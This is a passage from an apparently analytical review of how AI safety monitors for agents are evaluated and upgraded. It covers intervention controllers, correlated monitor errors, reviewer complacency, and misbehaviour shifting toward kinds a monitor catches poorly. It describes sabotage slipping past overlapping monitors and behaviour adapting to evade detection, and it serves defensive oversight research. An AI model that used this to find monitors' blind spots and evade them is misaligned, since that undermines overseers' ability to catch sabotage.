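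Chance can also inflate both the recovery and disruption rates, because an agent may fail a task on one attempt and complete it on the next without help. These changes cancel out on average in the net result. The pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA are harder to explain, because 66 recoveries and 31 disruptions for Qwen imply a net gain, yet all four variants lowered its success on both benchmarks.

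Despite these problems, the large losses for MiniMax are good evidence of net harm. But the experiment does not test whether a critic with a better offline score leads to worse results, because only the small critic intervened. Vasudev and colleagues also trained larger critics with 14 billion parameters, the best of which had an AUROC of 0.93, slightly lower than the small critic's.

### The same alarms with a different action

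Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, varied the response to the same alarms. Their monitor predicts whether a coding agent will fail to fix a software issue from SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. After an alarm, a program stops the attempt and the same agent starts again. In a cold restart, the agent keeps nothing from the first attempt. In an edit-preserving restart, it still loses the earlier conversation, but it can inspect the code changes from the stopped attempt and choose whether to apply them.

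For the agent Qwen3.6-27B, the researchers chose a threshold meant to flag 25% of successful runs. Their percentages correspond to these counts over 500 runs:

| | Cold restart | Edit-preserving restart |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failing runs flagged | 114 of 167 | 114 of 167 |
| Rescued by the restart | 23 | 33 |
| Successful runs flagged | 80 of 333 | 80 of 333 |
| Spoiled by the restart | 22 | 7 |
| Net change in successes | +1 | +26 |

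The agent's success rate rose from 66.6% to 66.8% with cold restarts and to 71.8% with restarts that kept its edits. Cold restarts helped little because the agent failed 33.4% of the time on its own, barely above their break-even rate of 32.4%. Keeping the edits lowered the break-even rate to 9.6%, so those restarts helped more. Any offline score would be the same for both systems because they used the same monitor.

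The better restart also increased the agent's token use by 44%, compared with 18% for a cold restart. Part of the increase came from letting the agent finish its current edits after the alarm. Waiting spoiled 8.8% of the successful runs that the monitor flagged, compared with 18.8% when the program stopped the agent at once.

Wang and colleagues also tested a method in which a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, gives the agent advice during the run. This advice raised the weaker Qwen3.5-9B's success by 4.2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 3.2. Upgrading the agent can therefore make a helpful intervention harmful, even if the monitor stays the same.

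### Why failure risk is not enough

Monitors for image classifiers had a related problem. Developers often used out-of-distribution detectors, which look for images unlike the classifier's training data, and judged them by how well they did this. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argued in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should instead catch the classifier's mistakes, because a classifier can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. When they moderately brightened a set of test images, one classifier still labelled 80% of them correctly, so a detector that rejected all of them would mostly reject correct answers.

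One study simulated a detector that perfectly identified unusual (out-of-distribution) images, across 54 combinations of dataset and classifier. Even when those images showed kinds of object the classifier had no label for, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. It missed more when the images were distorted or altered to fool the classifier. The ranking of six real monitors also depended on whether they were scored on catching errors or on finding unusual images. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out at finding unusual images. These comparisons were all offline, so they show that the choice of scoring target can change which monitor looks best, but not what would happen in use.

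Predicting failure is closer to what an operator needs, but it leaves out whether anyone can prevent the failure. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, make the missing quantity explicit. Let *h* be everything that has happened in a run so far, and let *Q*ₐ(*h*) be the expected value of taking action *a* at that point, after costs. The advantage of an intervention *i* is:

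τᵢ(*h*) = *Q*ᵢ(*h*) − *Q*_continue(*h*)

A failure score estimates only how likely the agent is to fail if it continues. Suppose two runs each have an 80% chance of failure. A success is worth 1, a failure is worth −1, quitting is worth 0, and handing over to a stronger model subtracts 0.05. Continuing is then worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in both runs. In the first run, the stronger model would succeed 90% of the time, so a handover is worth 0.75 and is the best choice. In the second, it would succeed only 10% of the time, so a handover is worth −0.85 and quitting is best. A program that receives only the failure score has to treat both runs the same way.

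Zhang and colleagues call a score sufficient for control if a rule that uses only that score can always choose a best action. When the only options are to continue or intervene, the score has to show which is better, unless they are equally good. A failure score can meet this condition. For example, if every handover succeeded and had the same drawbacks, handing over would be equally good in every run, and the best choice would depend only on the risk of continuing.

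#### What recalibration can change

Making the probabilities more accurate does not solve the problem if the recalibration is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher original score always becomes a higher new score. For any such function *T*, score *g* and threshold *t*:

*T*(*g*(*h*)) > *T*(*t*) exactly when *g*(*h*) > *t*

An operator could therefore already flag the same sets of runs with the old score by using a different threshold. Recalibration can still change behaviour if the threshold stays fixed. In the experiment by Vasudev and colleagues, recalibration cut interventions on GLM-4.7 from 2.50 to 0.73 per task at the same 60% threshold, but raising the threshold on the raw score could have had the same effect. Calibrated probabilities are also useful to a program that combines them directly with the losses from possible outcomes.

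On ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues measured regret, the average value lost by not taking the best action. They recalibrated the agent's stated confidence with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores. This cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret was still 0.318 after they chose new thresholds.

Isotonic regression did worse on the failure score, raising regret from 0.358 to 0.462. It fits a non-decreasing step function, so it can give the same value to runs that had different scores, and no threshold can then separate them. It also made the failure score's calibration slightly worse in this test.

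#### Testing each action from the same point

Training a monitor to predict the value of intervening requires the outcomes of actions nobody took, which ordinary logs lack. Zhang and colleagues obtained them by prefix branching, which works in environments that a program can reset and replay:

1. Let the agent attempt a task, and record every step.
2. Choose a point in the run, and replay the recorded actions up to that point. Discard the replay if it differs from the original at any step.
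3. From that point, let the agent continue in one copy of the run and hand over to an expert in another. Quitting counts as zero.
4. Record the value of each outcome after costs.
5. Train a controller to choose between the actions using only information from before the branching point.

Once deployed, the controller picks one action and does not branch. Collecting both outcomes on ALFWorld took about twice as long as letting the agent continue alone. In a separate test with more possible actions, using a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the improvement.

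The most informative experiment changed only what the model learned to predict, keeping the inputs, type of model and method of choosing thresholds the same. Regret was 0.513 when the model predicted failure and 0.094 when it predicted the value of a handover. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the failure score did not separate these two groups.

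The failure score did poorly partly because thresholds were hard to choose with as few as four validation examples per run. In a related comparison, using hindsight on the test data to choose both the thresholds and the action for each score range reduced its regret from 0.506 to 0.275. A score trained on intervention outcomes and selected without hindsight still did better, with a regret of 0.229. On a second dataset, which had at least 57 validation examples per run, training on intervention outcomes instead of failures lowered regret from 0.295 to 0.098.

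The expert in these tests, a planner built into ALFWorld, was far more capable than the help available to most deployed agents. When Zhang and colleagues limited the planner to two steps, the score trained on the value of a handover had a regret of 0.316, worse than the failure score's 0.232. A controller that predicted the values of both continuing and handing over had the lowest regret of the three, at 0.106. A monitor trained on one intervention may therefore need retraining when the developer changes that intervention.

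#### The test on new tasks

Zhang and colleagues then ran the system live on 300 new ALFWorld tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over after a handover. They compared a program that acted on predicted failure with one that used a controller trained on the outcomes of both continuing and handing over.

| | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 0% | 24% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |
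| Act on predicted failure | 48% | 37% |
| Controller trained on outcomes of each action | 35% | 45% |

The new controller completed more tasks with fewer handovers. After penalties for failures, handovers and steps, its average value was 0.020, compared with −0.146 for acting on predicted failure. Quitting every task after the first step would have scored −0.010, only slightly worse than the controller, under this scoring system, which penalises a failure as heavily as it rewards a success. The results do not show how much of the improvement came from better handovers and how much from better decisions about when to quit.

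This result shows that a live system can do better when its training target includes the effect of the intervention. It does not show that the failure monitor caused net harm, because both ways of intervening were better than leaving the agent alone. It is also not a clean test of reversal, because the two programs differed in more than their accuracy at predicting failure.

The advantage was smaller on other benchmarks. Offline regret fell by 0.396 on ALFWorld but by only 0.076 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. It fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 0.019 on HotPotQA, where the uncertainty range included zero. On GSM8K and HotPotQA, the intervention had the same model redo its answer with a calculation or search tool. An intervention that always gave the right answer increased the controller's advantage on GSM8K from 0.028 to 0.127, but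 barely changed it on HotPotQA, from 0.043 to 0.052. The weak intervention was probably the main limit on GSM8K, while on HotPotQA the failure score may already have supported most of the right decisions.

### Intervening too often

Even a controller trained on the results of interventions can do damage if it intervenes repeatedly. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built such a controller, SURE-Act, for agents that use software tools. At each decision, it chooses whether the agent should ask the user a question, look something up, make a reversible change or make an irreversible one. To train it, they copied the environment at 1,036 decision points, tried every permitted type of action at each, and then let the agent finish the task alone.

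When the controller chose actions throughout each task, it overrode the agent in 93% of decisions and lowered the benchmark score by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then added a stopping rule that returns control to the agent for the rest of the task once the controller chooses the same type of action three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23% of decisions, and the score rose to 0.034 above what the agent scored alone.

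The difference arises partly because each training label gives the value of one intervention followed by the agent working alone, so the labels don't cover what happens after several interventions in a row. Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.77). The rules also differed in other ways, so this correlation can't show that frequent intervention caused the losses. Adding the stopping rule to the same controller provides more direct evidence.

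It is less certain how much the learned choices contributed. A fixed schedule that intervened about as often as SURE-Act, but always with the same type of action, raised the score by 0.008, compared with 0.028 for SURE-Act in the same test. The uncertainty range for the difference included zero. The range for SURE-Act's original gain of 0.034 also included zero when Liu and colleagues allowed for similarities between related tasks. SURE-Act's labels were also unstable, with the best action changing at 345 of 725 decision points when Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling.

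### Adding the cost of harm

The main results above concern task success, sometimes with a penalty for interventions or extra steps, so they are not enough to judge a monitor meant to prevent theft or sabotage. Liu and colleagues did count one kind of harm, critical errors, in which an agent makes an irreversible change without the required permission. With the stopping rule, SURE-Act improved the overall score but increased the rate of critical errors by 2.2 percentage points in the main test. The rules that lowered the overall score all made critical errors less common. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their result as being about task competence, not safety.

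*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring a monitor's effect on safety separately from its effect on useful work. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost because of the monitor. Vasudev's formula for the change in success covers only useful work, so its break-even rate can rule out an intervention whose safety gain would easily justify the lost tasks.

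To include harm in the break-even rule, put everything in units of completed tasks. Let *a* be the average harm that intervention prevents per run that would have failed, and let *b* be the average harm that it causes per run that would have succeeded. The net benefit per run becomes:

*p*(*r* + *a*) − (1 − *p*)(*d* + *b*)

Setting this to zero gives the new break-even failure rate:

*p*\* = (*d* + *b*) / (*r* + *a* + *d* + *b*)

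In the ALFWorld pilot, *r* was 0.12 and *d* was 0.56. If one failure in 100 does as much harm as 1,000 unfinished tasks, and intervention prevents half of that harm, *a* is 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5. If the intervention itself does no harm, the break-even failure rate falls from 82% to about 10%. An agent that failed 20% of its tasks would then be worth interrupting, even though interrupting it would lower its success rate by 42 percentage points.

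The intervention may also cause harm, which Guerin and colleagues include in their measure of safety gain. For example, stopping an agent halfway through a database update could corrupt the records. If such interruptions turned one would-be success in 1,000 into an equally harmful accident, *b* would be 1, and the break-even rate would rise from about 10% to 23%.

Sabotage needs a slightly different calculation, because an agent can complete its task and do harm in the same run. In the earlier invented example, monitor A caught 14 harmful runs a day and raised 200 false alarms. Suppose a program blocked all 214 runs, each block meant one fewer completed task, and blocking always prevented the harm. The company would lose about 15 completed tasks for each harmful run it stopped. If preventing one harmful run is worth more than that, the company should keep the monitor, even though an experiment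 that counted only task success would record a loss.

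## Reviewers and models that relied on the old monitor

Before anyone acts on a monitor's output, it usually goes to a second model that filters the alarms, a rule that combines several scores, or a person who decides whether to escalate. Each adapts to the monitor. Developers train the filter on the old monitor's output, including its mistakes, and reviewers learn which alarms they can dismiss. A new monitor may make fewer mistakes but different ones, so a filter, rule or reviewer adapted to the old monitor can do worse.

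### Improvements that hurt the next model

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied this problem in systems where an upstream model's output feeds into downstream models. An improvement is self-defeating if developers replace an upstream model with one that does better on its own fixed test, and at least one downstream model then does worse on its own test, even after they retrain it on the new inputs. This definition leaves out damage that retraining would repair, but a team that swaps a monitor without updating the rest of the pipeline can cause that damage too.

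To find where the loss comes from, Wu and colleagues start with the downstream model's excess error, which is how much worse it does than the best possible system. They split it into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

- Upstream error would remain even if the downstream model made the best possible use of what it receives. It rises when the new output lacks something the downstream task needs. An image model that learns to separate cats from dogs, for example, may improve by representing all dogs alike, which makes its output useless for telling breeds apart.
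- Approximation error arises when the downstream model is too simple to use its input fully. A classifier that can only draw straight boundaries gains nothing from more accurate positions if the two classes now lie on either side of a curve.
- Estimation error comes from learning with limited data and imperfect training. Better input may call for a more complex rule, and the available examples may be too few to learn it.

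All three can occur in a monitoring pipeline. Suppose one model condenses each transcript into a short report, and a second model uses the report to decide whether to alert a person. A new version of the first model might recognise attacks more accurately but leave out the details that distinguish an intruder from a hired security tester. That would be upstream error, and only a change to the reports could fix it. The developer would need a different second model if the current one is too simple to use richer reports, or more labelled cases if it has only a few dozen confirmed incidents to learn from.

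Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a detection system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model compares the images from two cameras and estimates disparity, the sideways shift of each point between them, which a program converts to distance. Two other models use the resulting three-dimensional map to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced a disparity model trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity. On KITTI, a standard driving dataset, the average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21, but after retraining, the average precision of car detection, a score out of 100, also fell, from 39.91 to 38.75.

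A drop of about one point is small, but it also occurred with a second type of car detector and with another way of scoring the detections. The likely reason is that the new disparity model was better at close range and worse at long range. Its error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.11 to 1.20 beyond that. Most cars were relatively far away, whereas the averages imply that about 80% of the points in the disparity test lay within 20 metres. A monitor's offline score can mislead in the same way if the test set consists mainly of short transcripts and the next model handles mainly long ones.

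Pedestrian detection had a different problem. The test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparity model was more accurate, yet one detector's precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64. Its training data also included distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model raised its precision from 30.53 to 34.20. This supports their explanation, but 34.20 is still no better than the 34.42 it had achieved with the old disparity model and all the training data. A second pedestrian detector did improve, from 43.02 at the start to 46.14.

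Upstream accuracy still matters a lot. Car detection reached 68.06 with perfect disparities, far above its score with either model. Wu and colleagues note that upstream improvements often help downstream models but are not guaranteed to.

### Monitors that miss the same attacks

When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, the best version of one depends on the other. Wu and colleagues call the loss from a poorly matched pair the compatibility error. Improving one model can increase this error in two ways. The two models' errors may have cancelled out, so correcting one model means the other's errors are no longer offset. Or the improved model may produce nearly the same output as the other, so the downstream model loses a second source of information.

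Losing a second source is a particular danger for a developer who runs two monitors and investigates whenever either raises an alarm. In an invented example, the first monitor catches 70 of 100 attacks, and the developer replaces the second with a more accurate one that has the same false-positive rate.

| Invented example, 100 attacks | Old second monitor | New second monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacks the second monitor catches | 60 | 80 |
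| Among the 70 that the first monitor catches | 36 | 68 |
| Among the 30 that the first monitor misses | 24 | 12 |
| Attacks that at least one monitor catches | 94 | 82 |
| Attacks that both monitors catch | 36 | 68 |

The second monitor's detection rate rises from 60% to 80%, but the number of attacks that escape both monitors triples, from 6 to 18. The combined detection rate is:

*d*₁ + (1 − *d*₁) × *m*

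Here *d*₁ is the first monitor's detection rate and *m* is the share of its misses that the second monitor catches. The upgrade lowers *m* from 80% to 40%. A developer who knew only the two monitors' detection rates and assumed independent errors would expect the pair's detection rate to rise from 88% to 94%.

The same upgrade would help if the second monitor filtered the first one's alarms, so that reviewers saw only the cases both monitors flagged. Attacks reaching reviewers would rise from 36 to 68. But if the monitors also shared false alarms, the filter would remove few of them. So whether overlap helps or hurts depends on how the developer combines the monitors, and separate offline scores don't measure overlap.

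Such overlap is plausible because many monitors are language models, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much. Simple agreement would be misleading, since two models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are independent. The researchers' measure, CAPA, removes this expected agreement:

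CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models agreed on 91% of the questions, CAPA would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. It is 0 when the models' errors are independent and 1 at most. For multiple-choice questions, CAPA also accounts for which wrong answer each model picks and the probability the model assigns to it.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their higher accuracy would explain. Question difficulty did not seem to account for the trend, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

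Similarity also affected how models judged one another. Nine models marked the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because capable judges resemble other capable models, which do give better answers. But the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

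A judge that shares an agent's misconception will tend to accept the resulting error. A monitor built on a newer model from the agent's own family could do well on a mixed test set and still miss that agent's typical mistakes, even if the two don't collude. This is an inference from exam questions, where the models had no reason to hide anything, and spotting sabotage in a long transcript is a different task. The models also date from early 2025 or before, and the findings are correlations. Goel and colleagues point out that proving causation would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do. But a developer with two monitors and a set of test attacks can easily measure the overlap directly by counting the attacks that both miss.

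### The alarm and the reviewer as one detector

Engineers faced a similar problem with human operators long before language models. In aircraft cockpits, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, an alarm alerts an operator, who examines the evidence and decides whether to act. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses the alarm and the operator together using signal detection theory, which describes how an observer decides from noisy evidence whether a signal is present. The observer's sensitivity is how well the evidence separates signal from noise, and the criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the observer reports a signal. In their analysis, the alarm and the operator each have a noisy source of evidence, and the two sources are partly correlated.

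Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best detection and false-alarm rates for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting does not give the best results for the whole system. The system's performance is highly sensitive to how the operator's strategy interacts with the threshold. They concluded that designers could greatly improve performance by setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload.

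The best alarm threshold for a monitor and reviewer together can be looser or stricter than the best one for the monitor alone. If reviewers have plenty of time, they can reject most false alarms, so the threshold can be looser than it would be if alarms blocked actions automatically. If reviewers are busy, every extra alarm takes time from the others, and a stricter threshold may work better. The correlation between the monitor's evidence and the reviewer's also matters, because a reviewer who reads only the monitor's summary shares its blind spots and adds less than one who opens the transcript.

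Suppose a monitor flags 80% of attacks and reviewers confirm 90% of the attacks it flags. If the company acts only on confirmed alarms, the system catches:

0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of attacks

A new monitor flags 88% of attacks, but reviewers confirm only 75% of those:

0.88 × 0.75 = 66% of attacks

The monitor's detection rate rose by eight percentage points, but the whole system's fell by six. To match the system's old rate, reviewers would have to confirm at least 72/88, or about 82%, of the attacks that the new monitor flags.

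If the new monitor flags every attack that the old one did, the subtlety of the newly flagged attacks can't explain the whole drop in the confirmation rate. Out of 100 attacks, the new monitor would flag the original 80 and eight more. Reviewers who rejected all eight but treated the others as before would still confirm 72. If they confirm only 66, they must be rejecting at least six attacks that they would have confirmed before. They might have less time for each alarm or find the new monitor's explanations harder to follow. If the new monitor misses some attacks that the old one caught, the different mix of attacks could also explain the drop.

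### Updates that break reviewers' habits

Reviewers learn from experience where a monitor can be trusted. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study, found that software developers oversee coding agents through ad hoc practices and rules of thumb that keep changing as they work. An upgrade can suddenly make such rules wrong. If a monitor has always been reliable about data exports, a reviewer may stop checking the exports it rates as safe. A new version that is better overall but worse on exports will then let through attacks that the old one would have caught.

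In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this in an online game. Paid workers labeled 150 objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. They earned 4 cents each time they accepted correct advice and lost 16 cents each time they accepted wrong advice. They could also buy a guaranteed correct answer, but then made no money on that object. Always accepting Marvin's advice would earn nothing on average, so workers could only make money by learning when it was wrong. Its errors followed a pattern. For example, it might always be wrong about blue squares.

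Halfway through, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers the update was compatible, meaning it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now be wrong only about small blue squares. For others the update was incompatible, meaning it fixed some errors but introduced new ones. Workers with the compatible update did better than those with no update. Workers with the incompatible update did worse, even though Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to learn a new error pattern.

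This is direct evidence of reversal in a team of people and an AI, but the payoffs made reversal easy to produce. A worker who knew exactly when to accept Marvin's advice would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, a gain of 15 cents over the remaining 75 objects. Accepting one piece of wrong advice cost 16 cents, more than the entire gain. Bansal and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and missing an attack is also far worse than checking a harmless transcript. If the penalty for mistakes were smaller, the same update might help the team.

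The disruption was also temporary, since performance stabilised again once workers had adjusted. But they received feedback on every object. A reviewer who wrongly dismisses an alarm about sabotage may never find out, so reviewers could take much longer to adjust. If the company replaces its monitor every few months, they may spend much of their time working with outdated habits.

Ordinary retraining does little to prevent new errors. Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score for an update:

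compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

With each of two types of model, they trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000 for each of three tasks: predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and failure to repay loans. The second classifier had a higher AUROC in all six comparisons, but its compatibility with the first was only 0.40 to 0.76. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a much bigger change than most updates, so a routine retraining would probably introduce fewer new errors.

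### When a better aid reduces effort

Complacency is the loss of care that people develop when a system rarely fails. In alarm fatigue, people stop taking alarms seriously because most are false. A reviewer looking for rare sabotage can suffer from both at once, since most flagged transcripts are harmless and so are nearly all unflagged ones. An upgrade that reduces false alarms should ease the fatigue, but it may also make reviewers less likely to question a transcript the monitor has cleared.

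Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out how an AI adviser should behave if people check its advice selectively. In their model, the user either accepts a recommendation or solves the task alone. A correct decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task costs λ in effort. If the user would solve it correctly with probability *a*, and trusts the AI's stated confidence, the best policy is to accept whenever:

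confidence ≥ *a* − λ / (1 + β)

With a perfect user, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 75%. The user ignores recommendations below that threshold, so their accuracy has no value to the team. An AI could therefore help the team more if it became less accurate on uncertain cases but gave more confident, correct advice on the others.

The researchers trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected value instead of their own accuracy. In one artificial dataset, the classifier's accuracy fell by 16.5 percentage points while the expected value rose from 0.524 to 0.606. But expected value rises with confidence in the right answer, even when the extra confidence would not change the user's decision. When the researchers scored the actual decisions, the team's result improved in only three of 12 comparisons, all three on artificial data, and fell in all eight comparisons on real data about credit,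 reoffending and hospital deaths. The users were simulated. The work is a good theoretical argument that the most accurate adviser need not be the best one, but there is little evidence in it that this training method would help a real team.

Bansal and colleagues' simulated users respond to a confident recommendation only by saving effort, not by becoming careless. Dell'Acqua built the model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* around this choice to save effort. A worker can check a candidate thoroughly, which takes effort, or rely on the AI's signal. If the worker minds the effort of a check as much as a 10% risk of error, the worker checks only when the estimated probability that a candidate is good lies between 10% and 90%. With a useless AI, the worker is always unsure, so checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. With a fairly good AI, the worker accepts many signals that are right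 perhaps 95% of the time and so makes some mistakes, which disappear again if the AI is perfect.

In the model, checking always gives the right answer, which exaggerates what is lost when people stop checking. The worker's choice to check less is also reasonable, because the saved effort matters more to them than the resulting errors. A company worried about sabotage might prefer a different trade-off, because a missed attack would harm the company, while the reviewer has to do the checking.

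Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 résumés each and judge whether each candidate had strong mathematical ability. The candidates came from an international survey that had tested their skills, so the right answers were known. Recruiters were randomly assigned to get either no AI advice or advice from an AI that was about 75%, 85% or almost 100% accurate, and those with an AI were told its accuracy. The main results cover the last 32 résumés and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

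| AI advice | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per résumé |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Almost 100% accurate | 84.8% | 18.8 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI did slightly better than those with the 85% AI, but the one-percentage-point difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also reflected the recruiters' confidence, the difference was borderline (*p* = 0.05 and 0.06). The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the better AI made recruiters less accurate, but stronger evidence that it brought little or no gain. The *p*-value of 0.52 implies a 95% range of roughly −4 to +2 points for the effect of switching to the better AI, although that AI was 10 points more accurate on its own.

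The evidence on effort is clearer, but it does not quite fit the title. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent almost as long as those with no AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder, but there is little sign that the better one made them work less than they would have alone. The number of times recruiters clicked to see more information did not differ significantly either.

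Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the experiment. Recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the 85% AI, but their actual accuracy was 74%. They overrode correct advice more often than they corrected mistakes, so the problem was not that they trusted the AI too much. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in more than the stated accuracy. The better one was described as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the other as performing "well" and making "some". This wording could have affected how recruiters behaved, and Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate.

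*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that people tend to disregard automated aids that aren't perfectly accurate, even when the advice might help. Collins recommends removing people from the decision for simple prediction tasks, but this is harder to justify for a sabotage monitor. Dell'Acqua knew the right answer for every candidate and could measure the AI's accuracy on the same kind of case. A developer with few real examples of sabotage can't be nearly as sure of the monitor's accuracy.

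In the same experiment, recruiters with any AI advice were about six percentage points more accurate on average than those without it, and the nearly perfect AI produced by far the best results. A large enough improvement in a monitor may therefore outweigh any drop in reviewers' attention, even if a moderate one does not.

#### People overseeing AI agents

Recent studies of coding agents suggest people often rely on the absence of warning signs. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants programming tasks with an agent that produced either correct code, code with a hidden defect that passed the automated checks, or code that visibly failed them. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence, yet they felt highly confident. In earlier interviews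 with 12 regular AI users, one said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Automated checks resemble a monitor in that passing them reassures the reviewer. If people feel more reassured when a better monitor raises no alert, they may look less hard for the attacks it still misses. The experiment does not test this directly, because the researchers varied the agent's output and not the quality of the checks.

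*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers became more likely to approve the agents' code as they gained experience, while approval of code written by people fell over the same period. This could be complacency, but the agents also received updates during the study, so reviewers may have been right to approve more. Distinguishing these explanations would take an independent count of the defects that reviewers let through.

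Fewer checks do not always mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users let the agent act without asking for approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They may have shifted their attention from routine requests to moments when something looked wrong. That can work well when problems are visible, but the hidden defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gave people no sign that they should step in.

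### Upgrading without breaking what depends on the monitor

Developers can train a new monitor to avoid new errors. Bansal and colleagues (2019) add a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on cases the old version got right)

In this formula, λ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty applies only where the old version was correct, so it doesn't train the new version to copy old mistakes. On the three prediction tasks, Bansal and colleagues could make updates noticeably more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but accuracy fell more when they pushed compatibility close to its maximum. Wu and colleagues suggest a related method, positive-congruent training. They also suggest calibrating each model's output so that the next model receives scores on a stable scale.

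When attacks are rare, a compatibility score for all cases combined is almost meaningless. In the earlier example of 100,000 runs a day, monitor A caught 14 of the 20 harmful runs and raised 200 false alarms. A replacement that treated every harmless run the same way but missed all 14 attacks would still have a compatibility score above 0.999. The developer should calculate a separate score for attacks, and list the attacks that the old monitor caught and the new one misses. If two monitors run side by side, the developer should also test the new one on the attacks that the other misses, because a less accurate monitor can be the better choice if it catches more of them.

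The most useful numbers about reviewers come from seeded cases, the synthetic attacks that GovAI wants companies to send through the whole pipeline. A company can measure the share of these attacks that reaches human review and the share of those that reviewers escalate, which correspond to the 80% and 90% in the worked example. By tracking the two separately, it would notice if an upgrade raised the first and lowered the second. If the seeded attacks are too obvious, reviewers will escalate nearly all of them, and the company may mistake this for evidence that reviewers are still paying attention.

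The most direct remedy is to retrain the parts that depend on the monitor. The pedestrian detector shows that this may require different training data as well as new inputs. Developers can also train several models jointly, so that errors in the final decision influence the upstream models. Wu and colleagues caution that joint training won't always solve the problem, because different downstream tasks may need conflicting things from the same upstream model, and an outside company may supply a model that the developer can't change. Reviewers need retraining too. Bansal and colleagues suggest explaining to users how a model has changed, and a more compatible update leaves less to explain. For a monitor, the explanation could include examples of attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses, so that reviewers know where they can no longer rely on the monitor.

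## When deploying a monitor changes the behaviour it scores

Reviewers adjust to a new monitor, and the people and AI systems it monitors may adjust too. The mix of behaviour it scores then differs from the mix in its test data. A dataset collected before deployment can't capture that change, because the new monitor's alarms cause it.

### A better score and a harder mix

In a hypothetical example, misbehaviour is either easy or hard to see. A developer replaces its monitor with one that is better at catching the easy kind but slightly worse at catching the hard kind.

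| Invented example | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection rate, easily seen kind | 80% | 95% |
| Detection rate, hard-to-see kind | 10% | 5% |
| Mix in the test data (easily seen : hard to see) | 90:10 | 90:10 |
| Offline detection rate | 73% | 86% |
| Live mix once behaviour has settled | 60:40 | 20:80 |
| Live detection rate | 52% | 23% |

Each overall rate weights the two detection rates by the mix. For the new monitor:

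offline: 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86

live: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.23

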